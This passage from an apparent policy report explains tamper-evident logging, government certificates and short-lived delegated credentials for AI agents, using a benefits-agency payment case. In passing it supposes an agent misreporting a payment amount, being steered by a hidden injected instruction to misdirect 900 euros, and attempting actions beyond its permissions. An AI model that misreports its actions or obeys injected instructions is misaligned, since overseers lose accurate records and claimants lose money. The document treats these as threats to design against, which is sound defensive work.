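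The hash function is public, however, so whoever controls the file can change entry 7,001 and recompute every later hash to produce a consistent chain. The last entry is even easier to change because no later entry depends on it. When Bindschaedler and colleagues edited a chained log at ten positions, the check caught nine edits and missed the one in the final entry. Replaying the chain therefore confirms that nobody has altered or shortened the log only if the checker already has a recent hash that the operator could not change. Ojewale and colleagues are too optimistic when they write that replaying the chain is enough.

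Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, add a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere both start with the same key, A₀. For each entry, the logging machine computes a message authentication code (MAC), a kind of hash that nobody can produce without the key. It then replaces the key with a hash of itself and destroys the old one. Leaving out the encryption of the entries and some fixed labels, the steps are:

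zᵢ = MAC(Aᵢ, hᵢ)

Aᵢ₊₁ = H(Aᵢ)

An intruder who takes over the machine after entry 7,001 finds only the key for entry 7,002. Nobody can run the hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier key or forge a MAC for an altered entry. The intruder can still delete entries, but the trusted machine will detect the gap when the two next connect. This property, called forward security, protects only entries logged before the takeover, because afterwards the intruder can log anything.

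Schneier and Kelsey's method offers less protection against tampering by the model company itself, which owns the logging machine and could have kept a copy of A₀. With that copy, it could rewrite the whole log. Checking a MAC also requires the secret key, so a claimant's lawyer would need help from whoever runs the trusted machine to verify the log.

A Merkle tree lets anyone do the checking. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, specify one for public logs of website certificates, which allow the owner of a site to notice a certificate that an authority should never have issued. The tree combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line. Each entry gets a leaf hash, and each pair of hashes gives a parent hash one level up:

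leaf = H(0x00 ‖ entry)

parent = H(0x01 ‖ left ‖ right)

The pairing continues until one hash remains. This is the root, and it depends on every entry. The different prefixes, 0x00 and 0x01, prevent a forger from passing off a parent as an entry. If the number of entries is not a power of two, the left branch takes the largest power of two below the total. With seven entries the tree looks like this, where L1 is the leaf hash of entry 1, L12 is the parent of L1 and L2, and so on:

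```
                   root
              /            \
         L1234              L567
        /     \            /    \
     L12       L34      L56      L7
    /   \     /   \    /   \
   L1   L2   L3   L4  L5   L6
```

To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the operator supplies the hashes L3, L12 and L567, which together form an inclusion proof. The checker hashes entry 4 to get L4, combines L3 with L4 to get L34, combines L12 with L34 to get L1234, and combines that with L567 to get the root. If the result equals the published root, the checker has confirmed that the entry is in the log without reading any other entry.

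The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, so a log of n entries needs at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ hashes. For 10,000 entries the maximum is 14, because 2¹³ = 8,192 is too few and 2¹⁴ = 16,384 is enough. Each SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so 14 hashes take 448 bytes. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) reports the same size, measured at 10,000 entries in PunkGo, a program that logs the actions of AI agents on a personal computer. A tree with ten million entries would need at most 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. In the 10,000-entry log, entry 7,001 needs all 14 hashes because it is among the first 8,192, while entries after those sit on shorter branches and need 12 or fewer. In a hash chain, a checker would have to work through all 2,999 later entries to get from entry 7,001 to the end.

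A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose an auditor saved the root, H(0x01 ‖ L12 ‖ L3), when the log above had three entries. The operator supplies L3, L4, L12 and L567. The auditor first combines L12 and L3 to rebuild the root she saved, then uses all four hashes to rebuild the current root. If anyone had changed one of the first three entries, L12 or L3 would be different and at least one of the two results would be wrong. For 10,000 entries, a consistency proof contains at most 15 hashes.

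The operator periodically signs the root together with the entry count and the time. This signed tree head commits the operator to everything logged so far. If the model company issued one on 16 March and edited entry 7,001 in April, it could not produce a valid consistency proof between the March tree head and a later one. To detect the edit, the agency would only need to have kept the March tree head.

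### What the proofs cannot show

A valid proof does not cover events that nobody logged. If the agent had made another payment through an account that the recorder did not cover, the tree would still be consistent without it. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their system's goals. The system can detect a missing batch of entries, but not an event that somebody left out before the batch was sealed.

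An entry with a valid proof can also be false, because PunkGo records what an agent reports having done. When the agent reports running a command, PunkGo checks that the report has the right fields, but not that the command ran or gave the stated result. An agent that paid 480 euros and reported 840 would get a valid entry with a valid 448-byte proof.

Finally, two readers may hold valid proofs from different logs. The model company could keep one tree for the agency and another for the regulator, each with a different entry 7,001, and sign both tree heads. Each reader would see a consistent history. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest log operator can do this and say users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. Bindschaedler and colleagues created ten such forks. They detected none with a hash chain or a Merkle tree, but detected all ten by comparing the roots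 with copies published elsewhere.

### Witnesses, receipts and compulsory recording

The agency and the regulator could detect a split log by comparing tree heads, but they may never do so, and outside witnesses can do it for them. A witness is a server that stores the last tree head it received from each log. When the operator submits a new tree head with a consistency proof, the witness checks the proof and signs the tree head if the proof is valid. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, readers can require signatures from a quorum of witnesses before they trust an inclusion proof.

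If readers require signatures from a quorum of N out of M witnesses, any two quorums share at least 2N − M witnesses. With three out of five, they may share only one, and if the model company controlled that witness, it could get both versions of its log signed. With four out of five, they share at least three, but two witnesses going offline would stop readers accepting new tree heads.

This arithmetic assumes that all readers use the same list of witnesses. A contributor on the mailing list of Sigsum, a project for logging digital signatures, pointed out that readers who trust entirely separate sets of witnesses could still be shown different trees. The agency and the regulator would therefore need to agree on their witnesses beforehand.

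Witnesses do not judge what is in the log. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get a Witness Network* gives the example of a firmware log, where a witness cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Witnesses also need to be independent. Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source recorder for agents. The recorder's witness stores the number of entries and the latest hash, but Zorz notes that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers. Public witness services are still developing. Transparency.dev lists test witnesses run by Google, while the production version is in preparation.

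Schneier and Kelsey suggested a simpler arrangement in which machines record each other's latest hashes. The agency, the model company and the cloud company could exchange tree heads every hour and log them. The model company could then rewrite an entry from March undetected only if the other two altered their logs as well. This gives the agency much of the benefit of witnesses without involving another organisation, though the claimant would have to trust that the three had not colluded.

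Receipts help expose missing entries. When a Certificate Transparency log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed timestamp as a receipt, which commits the operator to adding the entry within a fixed period. The model company could return a similar receipt for each request. If the agency had a receipt for request 7,001 and the company could not produce an inclusion proof, the receipt would be evidence against the company. According to the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, users of newer transparency logs check the inclusion proof instead of relying on the operator's promise.

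A receipt is possible only where a second party knows about the event, so nobody outside the cloud company gets one when a technician swaps a machine. An agency would also gain very little from receipts if it filed them and never asked for a proof. The design in Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* relies on auditors who repeatedly challenge the operator to prove that old entries are still present and that the log agrees with what they saw before.

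A designer can record events that have no outside observer by putting the recorder at a point every action must pass. PunkGo does this by checking each action against the agent's permissions and budget, writing the entry and returning a receipt. It can also hold an action until a person approves it, and it logs both the request and the answer. Zhang calls the resulting property completeness, but the agent runs commands itself and reports them afterwards, so a command it never reports leaves no entry. PunkGo does not log refused actions either, although Zhang describes logging them as a possible extension. In a test with 20 actions, it recorded the 15 permitted ones but not the five attempts to exceed the agent's permissions. An investigator who suspected prompt injection would particularly want to see those attempts.

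The benefits agency could put the checkpoint in its payment system. The system would refuse any instruction without a signed receipt from the log, so the agent could not pay a claim without leaving an entry. Each payment would have to wait until its entry was safely stored. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) examines this delay for logs of policy decisions. The checkpoint would cover payments but not the documents the agent had read, and an administrator with another route to the bank could avoid it. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest using hardware to prove that the checkpoint is running unmodified software, which would make it harder to bypass but would not rule out a route around it.

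False entries are harder to deal with. Crosby and Wallach assume that the clients submitting events are trustworthy, which may not hold for an agent that reads letters from strangers. The best check is a record from another party that observed the same event. The bank statement would show 480 euros whatever the agent had reported, and the model company's log would show the figure its model returned. A joined trail makes these comparisons practical because the records share a claim number or a request number.

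### When a ledger adds anything

Esposito and colleagues go beyond witnessed logs and build their shared audit layer on a blockchain. Their design is for sovereign AI, which a state or organisation can run and govern without critical foreign dependencies. They argue that a system spanning independent organisations and jurisdictions needs a ledger because there may be no central auditor. To keep the cost down, they suggest a permissioned ledger, which only approved organisations can join, and would put only selected evidence on it.

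Neither a permissioned ledger nor a log with outside witnesses needs a central auditor. They differ in who decides what to write. With witnessed logs, each organisation writes its own entries and outsiders check that it only adds to them. The members of a permissioned ledger run a protocol to agree on every new entry and its order, so they can reject an entry that conflicts with an earlier one. If two agencies could both pay the same claim, a shared ledger could block the second payment, whereas witnessed logs would only reveal afterwards that both had paid. An ordinary database could also block it, if both agencies trusted one of them to run the database. A ledger is therefore worth considering when several organisations need a single up-to-date record and none will accept another as its operator.

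Classical protocols for reaching agreement tolerate dishonest members only if they make up less than a third of the total. A ledger run by the agency, the model company and the cloud company could not tolerate even one. To do so, they would need at least a fourth independent member. Zhang notes that Hyperledger Fabric, a permissioned ledger, can process more than 3,500 transactions per second, but considers the extra machinery unnecessary for one person's record of their own agents.

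Bindschaedler and colleagues make a better technical case for a blockchain, but it concerns public ones. Their system publishes a 32-byte root for each batch of entries on a chain that anyone can read. From test transactions, they estimate that recording 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $2.30 on a low-cost chain. They compared this approach with signed files, transparency logs and timestamping authorities, and found that only the public chain worked for parties who had not agreed in advance whose infrastructure to trust. A permissioned ledger lacks this advantage because its members must first agree on who runs it. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend permissioned chains only where nobody needs to settle disputes with outsiders.

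| | Log with outside witnesses | Permissioned ledger | Roots on a public blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the entries | Each organisation, in its own log | The members, after agreeing on each entry | Each organisation, in its own log |
| Whom or what readers must trust | Enough of the witnesses | Enough of the members | The chain's continued operation |
| What the parties must agree beforehand | A list of witnesses | Membership and rules | How to get access to the underlying records |
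| What happens to conflicting entries | Readers can find them afterwards | Members can reject them | Readers can find them afterwards |

All of these designs depend on someone recording events honestly. A ledger that contains only hashes cannot restore a record that its owner has lost or deleted. The benefits agency has contracts with the other organisations and could name the witnesses in those contracts, so a ledger would cost it more without giving the investigator any new information. A government that wants the evidence under national control could choose domestic witnesses, such as its audit office and several universities. Ministries that jointly maintain a list of valid delegations would have a better reason to consider a ledger. With or without a ledger, an investigator would still need a reliable way to establish whose keys signed the entries.

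## Using government public key infrastructure to identify people, machines and AI agents

An investigator who checks the signature on a log entry relies on a certificate, which is only as trustworthy as the authority that issued it. The agency, the model company and the cloud company could each issue certificates to their own staff and programs, but each would be vouching for itself. A government PKI gives them an issuer that neither company controls and that other public bodies already accept. Governments built these systems mainly to identify officials and citizens, and an agency can already use them for much of what people do with an AI system. Governments use them less consistently for machines, and state certificates for AI agents are still proposals.

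### How software checks a certificate

The root authority signs its own certificate, so no calculation can show that the certificate is genuine. Somebody has to install it in each computer's trust store, the list of authorities that the computer accepts. The root mostly signs certificates for subordinate authorities, which issue certificates to people and machines. The root's operators can therefore keep its key offline most of the time.

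Before issuing a certificate, an authority has to establish who is requesting it, a step called identity proofing. A US federal employee who needs a smart card shows identity documents, gives fingerprints and goes through a background check. A server can't do this, so a staff member applies on its behalf as its sponsor, and an AI agent would also need one.

A certificate policy sets the rules for identity proofing, for protecting the certificate authority's keys and for audits. Each level of assurance has a number, which the authority puts in the certificates it issues at that level. For example, one US number means that the private key is on a hardware token such as a smart card. A payment system could require that number and so refuse an approval signed with a key stored in a file on somebody's laptop.

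Suppose the head of housing benefits signs the approval for the agent to go live. Software that receives the approval carries out path validation:

1. It finds the authority that issued her certificate, then the one that certified that authority, until it reaches a root in its trust store.
2. Working back down from the root, it uses each authority's public key to check the signature on the next certificate.
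3. It checks each certificate's dates, policy number and revocation status, and whether each authority had permission to issue certificates at all.
4. It uses the public key in her certificate to check the signature on the approval.

The software rejects the approval if any check fails. If all of them pass, they confirm that her key signed the document, but not that she had the authority to approve a release. The agency would have to consult its own staff records for that.

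Software can check for revocation in two ways. The first is a certificate revocation list, which contains the serial numbers of revoked certificates and which the authority signs and publishes at intervals. The second is the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which lets software request the signed status of a single certificate. OCSP information is usually more current, but if the authority's server is down, the payment system must either accept certificates it cannot check or stop all payments.

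The delay matters more for agents than for people. A thief might steal the key of an agent that settles 60 claims an hour for just under 1,000 euros each. If the payment system downloads a revocation list once a day, the thief could make up to 1,440 payments, worth almost 1.44 million euros, after the authority revokes the certificate. If the system used OCSP to check the certificate before every payment and the authority updated its answers within a minute, the thief could make about one payment.

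Revocation also makes old signatures harder to verify. If the head of housing benefits signed a document in March and lost her card in June, an investigator in November would find a revoked certificate and would need evidence that the signature came before the loss. A trusted timestamp provides that evidence. A timestamping authority receives a hash of the signed document, adds the time and signs both.

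### The US Federal PKI

The US Federal PKI is a network of certification authorities that connects government bodies and companies. *Federal Public Key Infrastructure 101*, a guide from the General Services Administration, names the Federal Common Policy Certification Authority, or COMMON, as the network's root. Contractors issue most employees' certificates under this root. A few agencies, including the Defense and State departments, run their own authorities under their own policies.

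The main product is the Personal Identity Verification (PIV) card, a smart card that holds up to five certificates. Employees use it to enter buildings, log in to networks, sign documents and encrypt email. The network also issues what the guide calls "a small number" of certificates for devices on internal networks. This small number is a serious limitation for an AI system, because most of the parties that need to identify themselves are machines.

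Outside organisations connect through a second authority, the Federal Bridge. The bridge and an outside authority compare their policies and then certify each other, which is called cross-certification. The resulting certificates record which outside policy numbers correspond to which federal ones, so an agency's software can follow a path from a contractor's certificate through the bridge to COMMON. Ten PKIs that recognised one another directly would need 45 agreements, but with a bridge they need ten.

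Every participating authority must have an independent audit each year, according to *Federal PKI Governance and Compliance Audit Information*. The model company could join through an audited commercial authority without becoming part of the government. But bridges do not settle who is liable for a mistake. For example, an agency that relied on a false certificate from the model company's authority might have no contract with that authority. A literature review cited in *Evaluating National PKI Systems Under eIDAS 2.0* (Dicea and Dobre, 2025) found that bridges have serious limitations of scale and liability.

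Recognition outside government is also uneven. Adobe includes COMMON in its trust store, but Microsoft, Apple and Mozilla do not. If a US agency signed the approval as a PDF, a claimant's lawyer could verify it in Acrobat without installing anything. If the agency used a certificate issued under COMMON for a public website, the lawyer's browser would show a warning. The Federal PKI Policy Authority's *U.S. Federal Public Trust TLS PKI Certificate Policy* (2026) is the latest version of a separate policy for public web servers, but the General Services Administration's guide still describes the root for these certificates as planned.

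### Europe, South Korea and Japan

The EU uses national lists of trusted providers instead of a single root certificate authority. Under its eIDAS regulation, each member state supervises the companies and public bodies that provide trust services, and publishes a list of those that meet the "qualified" standard. Software anywhere in the EU can use these lists to decide which certificates to accept.

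Qualified services have a legal effect that a technical check alone lacks. A qualified signature has the same legal standing as a handwritten one. When an organisation applies a qualified seal, courts presume that the sealed data is intact and came from that organisation. Of the existing services, the seal probably suits an automated system best, because it doesn't imply that a person read and agreed to the content. The benefits agency could seal every payment record that its agent produces and keep signatures for the caseworker's own decisions.

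Dicea and Dobre compared seven EU countries using documents from early 2025 and found large differences in how they revoke certificates. Estonia answers OCSP queries automatically, while France's private providers mainly publish revocation lists and Romania's process is largely manual. An agency that accepts certificates from all three cannot assume that they will become invalid equally fast. The paper gives Estonia 4.8 out of 5 on its maturity index and Romania 2.4, but half of that score is the share of the population with a digital identity, so a country could score highly without having certified any servers. The paper also describes eIDAS 2.0, the revision that introduces a European digital identity wallet, as a proposal, although it became law in 2024.

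South Korea keeps its government PKI, for officials and agencies, separate from the system for citizens and companies. In 2020 it ended the special legal status of accredited certificates for citizens and companies, so private providers now compete on more equal terms. Japan's government PKI issues certificates to official posts and links certificate authorities through a bridge, while a separate service puts certificates for citizens on the national My Number Card. Certifying a post makes audit trails more useful, because a title such as "head of housing benefits" still identifies the role after the person has left.

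An official could use any of these systems to log in to an AI platform, as she would to a tax database. The login would identify her, but not the agents she then started.

### Uses at each layer of the stack

In the table, "in operation" means that the US Federal PKI or an EU trust service already supports the general use, whether or not an agency has applied it to AI.

| Layer | Possible use in the benefit case | Status |
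|---|---|---|
| Facility | Admit a technician to the machine hall | In operation for federal buildings |
| Hardware | Identify a server to the software that manages it | Available, but device certificates are few |
| Platform | Log in an administrator before she changes the configuration | In operation |
| Data | Show which official signed this year's rate table | In operation for documents |
| Model | Sign a model release | Not available under the US Common Policy |
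| Inference service | Identify the server that answers the agent | Available on federal internal networks |
| Applications and agents | Sign the go-live approval | In operation for documents |
| Applications and agents | Identify the agent itself | Proposal |
| All layers | Timestamp the state of a log | In operation as a general EU service |

The clearest gap is at the model layer, because the Common Policy does not allow code-signing certificates, which developers use to show that software came from them. An agency could work around this by having an official sign an approval document that contains the hash of the model's weights. The signature would show that the agency had approved that version, which is more useful to the benefits investigator than proof of who built it. This would protect the running system only if the inference service checked the hash each time it loaded the weights,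 and the model company would have to agree to that. The company could also sign the release with its own key.

If the model company keeps a transparency log, it could send the log's signed root to a timestamping authority every hour. Each timestamp would show that every entry so far existed by that time, without revealing any of them to the authority. But the authority would stamp both versions of a split log, so the agency would still need witnesses.

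Most uses of government PKI now in operation involve people. An agency could deploy them now to find out who entered the machine hall, who changed the configuration and who approved the release. It would learn much less about which programs communicated with each other between those events.

### The case for the state as issuer

States are better placed than private issuers to establish legal identity because they register births and companies. They can connect a certificate to a person or organisation that a court recognises. An AI company can confirm that a key belongs to a particular customer account, but it often has to rely on a state-issued document to identify the customer.

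If an agent pays the wrong person, the claimant needs somebody other than the software to sue or complain about. A certificate that ties the agent to a registered organisation gives her that organisation's name. EU law also puts some pressure on the provider that issues the certificate. A qualified provider that causes damage by breaking the eIDAS rules has to prove that it was not at fault to avoid liability, whereas the victim of an unqualified provider has to prove that the provider was at fault.

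The third advantage is recognition across agencies. The benefits office, the tax authority and the land registry could all accept one agent certificate without negotiating with the agent's vendor, and a single revocation could apply at all three. The US government does not yet have this for agents. Douglas Cossa, chief information officer of the US Intelligence Community, said in August 2026 that agencies had no unified identity system for the task and should "start with a common identity system". Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity 'on its head'* (2026) described the requirement as a digital birth certificate for people, devices and AI agents. Cossa's office planned to begin testing identity tools in the autumn.

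The comparison with a birth certificate is only partly helpful, because a person stays the same person, while an operator can copy an agent a hundred times in a minute, change its instructions or replace its underlying model. It isn't obvious which of these should require a new certificate. The state's registers don't help, because they identify the owner and not the software. The case for a state issuer is therefore strong for the person or organisation behind an agent but much weaker for the agent itself.

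### Estonia's agent codes

Estonia's plans have moved towards that narrower role. In June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal for "AI ID codes", which the Estonian government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026) described as official digital identities. Agents would act for people or organisations within set limits. An owner might let an agent view data but not prepare a payment, or allow payments only up to a certain sum.

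*Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) gives a personal account of how the design might work. Every Estonian resident has an eleven-digit personal code, which government registers and banks all use to refer to that person. The code isn't secret, and logging in requires a separate credential, such as an ID card with its PIN. A mandate links two codes and states who has granted authority to whom, for what and until when. With a mandate, an accountant can already file a company's taxes under her own identity.

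Under the design Ilves describes, a person would receive a second code, probably beginning with 9, for software acting on her behalf. The code would belong to her rather than to any particular program, so she could replace the software without registering again. Several agents could share the code. This avoids having to decide when an updated agent becomes a new one, but it could recreate the trouble with shared accounts. The log would not show whether her tax agent or her shopping agent had acted, unless the mandates or some further credential distinguished them.

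By October the government had narrowed the draft law to one agent per person at first, with no registration for companies, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). Economy minister Liina Vahtras said the codes would help distinguish people from the machines acting in their name, but would not give agents their own identities. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism and advised ministries not to approve the draft as written. No ministry had approved it by the deadline.

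Cybernetica's Arne Ansper made the most important technical objection: registering a code does not secure the agent, which would still have to prove its identity and sign documents about as securely as a person does with a national ID card. He is right that registration and authentication are different, since anyone can copy a code and stating it does not prove an agent's identity. Giving agents broad authority but weak credentials could leave people less secure than they are now.

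*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet nevertheless approved a bill on 12 November. The bill would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code. It still needs parliament's approval. If the bill keeps October's limits, it will not cover agents like the benefits agency's own, because the agency is not an individual. It would suit a claimant who asked an assistant to file her appeal.

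The office receiving that appeal would need a way to check the assistant's authority. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, from Estonia's Information System Authority (RIA), describes a one-million-euro project that addresses this need. Aruait runs from May 2026 to April 2028 and covers identifying agents and verifying their authority, deciding what services need to know about those responsible, setting common technical requirements, and testing one complete public service.

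RIA distinguishes between permission to read information, permission to act, and the need for a person's approval or signature. The claimant's assistant might be allowed to read her payment history without being allowed to file an appeal. Even if it could file one, she might still have to sign it herself. In October 2026 the project was still in the analysis stage and had no announced date for its market consultation.

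### A draft certificate for agents

X.509 is the standard format for certificates, and its users can add fields through extensions. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an extension for agents. Sharif, whose company CyberSecAI works on agent security, submitted the document as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. Anyone can submit such a document, and the IETF has not adopted or endorsed this one. The current version expires in January 2027.

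The extension has nine fields. The values below are for the benefits agent.

| Field | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| agentVersion | Version of the extension's format | 1 |
| trustLevel | Highest level of autonomy, from 0 (unknown) to 4 (critical) | 3, the lowest level that allows payments |
| capabilities | Named actions the agent may perform | read_data, pay |
| ownerOrganization | Organisation accountable for the agent | The benefits agency |
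| platformIdentifier | Software that manages the agent | The agency's agent platform |
| maxDelegationDepth (optional) | How many times the agent's authority may pass to further agents | 0 |
| killSwitchURI (optional) | Address for an order to halt the agent | The agency's emergency-stop service |
| agentClass (optional) | Field of work | 2, financial |
| signingKeyHash (optional) | Hash of a separate key for signing messages | Left out if the agent has only one key |

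Sharif suggests a certificate lifetime of 1 to 24 hours for an agent with a single task and at most 365 days for a permanent agent. A system that receives a request should validate the certificate path and check for revocation on every interaction. It must then confirm that both the trust level and the list of capabilities permit the action. An agent that got its authority from another agent should have no more authority than that agent had.

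This would give agencies a common way to identify an agent's owner and stop the agent. But the profile cannot properly express the caseworker's limit of 1,000 euros. It has a capability called "pay" but no field for an amount. Level 4 covers a "large_payment" but does not define "large". The agency could invent a capability such as "pay_under_1000", but other organisations' software would not be able to interpret it.

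Several design choices also make the limits weaker than they look. Software that doesn't recognise the extension may ignore it and accept the certificate. Sharif chose this for compatibility, but an old payment system would accept a valid certificate without applying any of its restrictions. An empty list of capabilities lets the agent do everything its trust level allows, although the draft advises against leaving the list empty. The issuing authority has to check only that the names of the requested capabilities follow the right format, not whether the capabilities are appropriate.

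The draft also contradicts itself. Its sample certificate gives a purchasing agent trust level 2 along with permission to purchase and approve orders, which the draft reserves for level 3. A system following the rules would refuse both actions. The draft also gives the extension two different identifying numbers, so programs built from different pages might not find each other's data. Its account of delegation mentions a reference to the parent agent inside the extension, but none of the extension's nine fields holds one. An editor could fix these errors fairly quickly, but they show that the work is at an early stage.

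Some companies already issue certificates to AI agents without waiting for a standard. In a survey of 300 IT leaders by the identity company HID, 16%, or about 48, said their organisations did so, Biometric Update reports in *16% companies already issuing AI agent certificates*. The figure was 18% in the United States and 13% in Europe, but a five-point gap between groups this small could easily be chance. HID sells PKI as a service, so it benefits if agent certificates look like a growing trend. The survey result is also about certificates issued by companies, so it is little evidence of demand for a state to issue them.

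### Identity, permission and good behaviour

One objection to agent certificates is that a certificate identifies an agent but doesn't show what it may do or whether it behaves well. The benefit case supports this objection, because the agent's certificate is still valid and its signature on the payment is genuine even when a hidden instruction causes it to misdirect 900 euros. A state certificate might even lead other agencies to trust the agent more than they should, because it looks official.

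Sharif's profile is meant to address part of this by putting permissions in the certificate. That helps with broad limits, such as a rule that the agent may never delete records, but works less well for permissions that change often. If a caseworker lowered her limit, a certificate valid for a year would still show the old one unless the authority revoked the certificate and issued another.

A better reply is that identity was never meant to guarantee conduct. A caseworker's smart card does not make her honest or careful, but the agency needs it to set her payment limit, trace her decisions and withdraw her access. Similarly, after the 900-euro payment, a distinct certificate for the agent would let the investigator separate its actions from the caseworker's. Once the certificate was revoked, every agency that checks revocation would stop accepting the agent. Both benefits depend on somebody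 noticing the problem, which the certificate does not help them do.

The objection therefore rules out claiming that certified agents are safe, but most of the reasons for certifying them still hold. It also suggests keeping the certificate simple. A certificate issued under a government root could name the agent's owner and rarely change, while separate short-lived credentials would list the permissions for each task. The benefits agent would then show the payment system proof that it belongs to the agency and a current permission to pay claim HB-20418 up to 1,000 euros.

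## Controlling access with short-lived credentials and delegated permissions

A government certificate can establish that the benefits agent belongs to the agency, but the agency still has to decide what the agent may do with each claim. The agency knows which caseworker handles claim HB-20418 today and whether somebody lowered her payment limit an hour ago, while an outside issuer doesn't. This is the main argument for having the organisation that runs a system issue its own credentials, make them expire within minutes, and recheck permissions at every request.

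Most organisations are some way from doing this. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of about 80 standards, papers and industry reports, cites a poll by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a fixed password for a program, and anyone who finds it in a configuration file can use it until somebody changes it. Gravitee sells software for managing agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious, but NIST has heard similar complaints.

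### NIST's agent identity project

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) builds example systems from commercial products. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a project that would apply existing identity standards to agents. Three of those standards are most relevant here.

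OAuth 2.0 lets a person give a program limited access to a service without sharing her password. An authorisation server issues the program an access token, usually a short signed message that specifies which service will accept it, what it permits and when it expires. OpenID Connect extends OAuth with a token that shows who logged in.

SPIFFE gives a running program a workload identity. SPIRE, the software that usually implements it, runs a helper on each machine. When a program requests a credential, the helper checks properties such as the program's operating-system account, the hash of its software package and the cloud machine it is running on. The program gets a certificate or signed token only if these match a registered entry, so a rogue program on the same machine can't get the benefits agent's credential just by requesting it. Otsuka and colleagues consider this the most mature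 part of agent identity, and report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE and OAuth together in production.

NIST's paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The NCCoE project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and invites further feedback. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 NIST blog post that draws on the comments, describes five bad habits: sharing people's credentials with agents, using long-lived keys, granting broad access, running agents under staff members' own accounts, and relying too heavily on human approval. The first four have much the same remedy, which is to give each agent its own identity and narrow, short-lived permissions. NIST argues that organisations can do this with current standards.

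Companies that answered a separate NIST consultation mostly wanted the same things, according to the Technology Policy Institute (2026), though several of them sell identity products. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

The NCCoE project covers agents inside an organisation and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources. It could therefore help the agency with its own agent, but not with a claimant's personal AI assistant that files an appeal.

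### Roles, attributes and zero trust

Role-based access control gives people permissions according to their job. If 40 caseworkers each need the same 25 permissions, an administrator can define one role and assign it 40 times instead of making 1,000 separate grants. But a role that lets caseworkers read housing claims cannot easily limit each caseworker to the claims she handles.

Attribute-based access control allows or denies a request based on facts about the caller, the resource, the action and the circumstances. A rule might allow a payment only if the claim belongs to the caseworker, her agent is registered for housing work, and the claimant's bank account hasn't changed in the past week. Booth and colleagues suggest the Next Generation Access Control standard, which represents users, resources and their attributes as a graph and can update permissions in response to events. For example,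 moving a claim to a colleague could immediately end the first caseworker's access to it, along with her agent's.

Both models can support least privilege, but that principle is harder to apply to an agent than to ordinary software. Booth and colleagues leave open how to set an agent's minimum permissions when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take.

Zero trust means that a request is not treated as more trustworthy because it comes from inside the organisation's network. In NIST's version, a policy decision point evaluates each request, and a policy enforcement point in front of the resource allows or blocks it. For the benefits agency, the enforcement point could be a gateway in front of the payment service.

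### Following one payment

Suppose the agency later moves payments into a separate sub-agent, so that the program reading claimants' letters has no direct connection to the payment service. The caseworker logs in with her smart card, opens claim HB-20418 and tells the agent to settle it. The agent extracts the facts from the file, and an ordinary calculator works out that the claimant should get 840 euros.

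| Token | Presented by | Accepted by | Acting for | Permission | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caseworker's application | Housing agent | Caseworker | Settle HB-20418: read its file and pay less than 1,000 euros | 10 minutes |
| 2 | Housing agent | Claims database | Caseworker | Read the file for HB-20418 and the rate table | 5 minutes |
| 3 | Housing agent | Payment sub-agent | Caseworker | Pay HB-20418 up to 840 euros | 5 minutes |
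| 4 | Payment sub-agent | Payment service | Caseworker | Pay HB-20418 up to 840 euros, once | 2 minutes |

The agent gets tokens 2 and 3 through token exchange. It proves its identity with its SPIFFE certificate, presents token 1 to the authorisation server, and asks for a narrower token. The new token names the caseworker as the subject and the agent as the actor, in separate fields. If the agent had reused the caseworker's token, the payment service could not have distinguished the agent from the caseworker.

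The sub-agent exchanges token 3 for token 4 in the same way. Token 4 lists the sub-agent as the current actor and the housing agent as an earlier one. Under the OAuth standard for token exchange, the payment service must treat earlier actors as information only, so the authorisation server has to check the chain before it issues each token.

Two OAuth extensions make token 4 more useful. A basic OAuth permission is a word such as "pay", but Rich Authorization Requests can add structured details such as an amount and a payee. The token can therefore include the 1,000-euro limit, which had no field in Sharif's certificate profile. The other extension, DPoP, ties a token to the sender's private key. The sub-agent signs each request with that key, so a thief who copies the token from a log cannot use it.

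The payment service checks the token's signature, expiry and intended recipient, along with the proof that the sender holds the key. It then queries the policy decision point to determine whether to pay.

When the agent settles claims overnight, there is no recent login, so the server would have to issue token 1 from the caseworker's standing delegation, D-311. Each token would still expire within minutes, but the agent could keep getting new ones until somebody withdrew D-311, so the delegation needs an expiry date too.

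### The intersection of three permissions

At any moment, the agent should be able to do only what the user, the agent and the task all allow:

effective authority = user's authority ∩ agent's authority ∩ task's authority

For spending limits, the intersection is the lowest of the three. For data, it is the records and actions common to all three.

| | Caseworker | Agent | This task | Effective authority |
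|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Up to 5,000 euros | Less than 1,000 euros | Up to 840 euros | Up to 840 euros |
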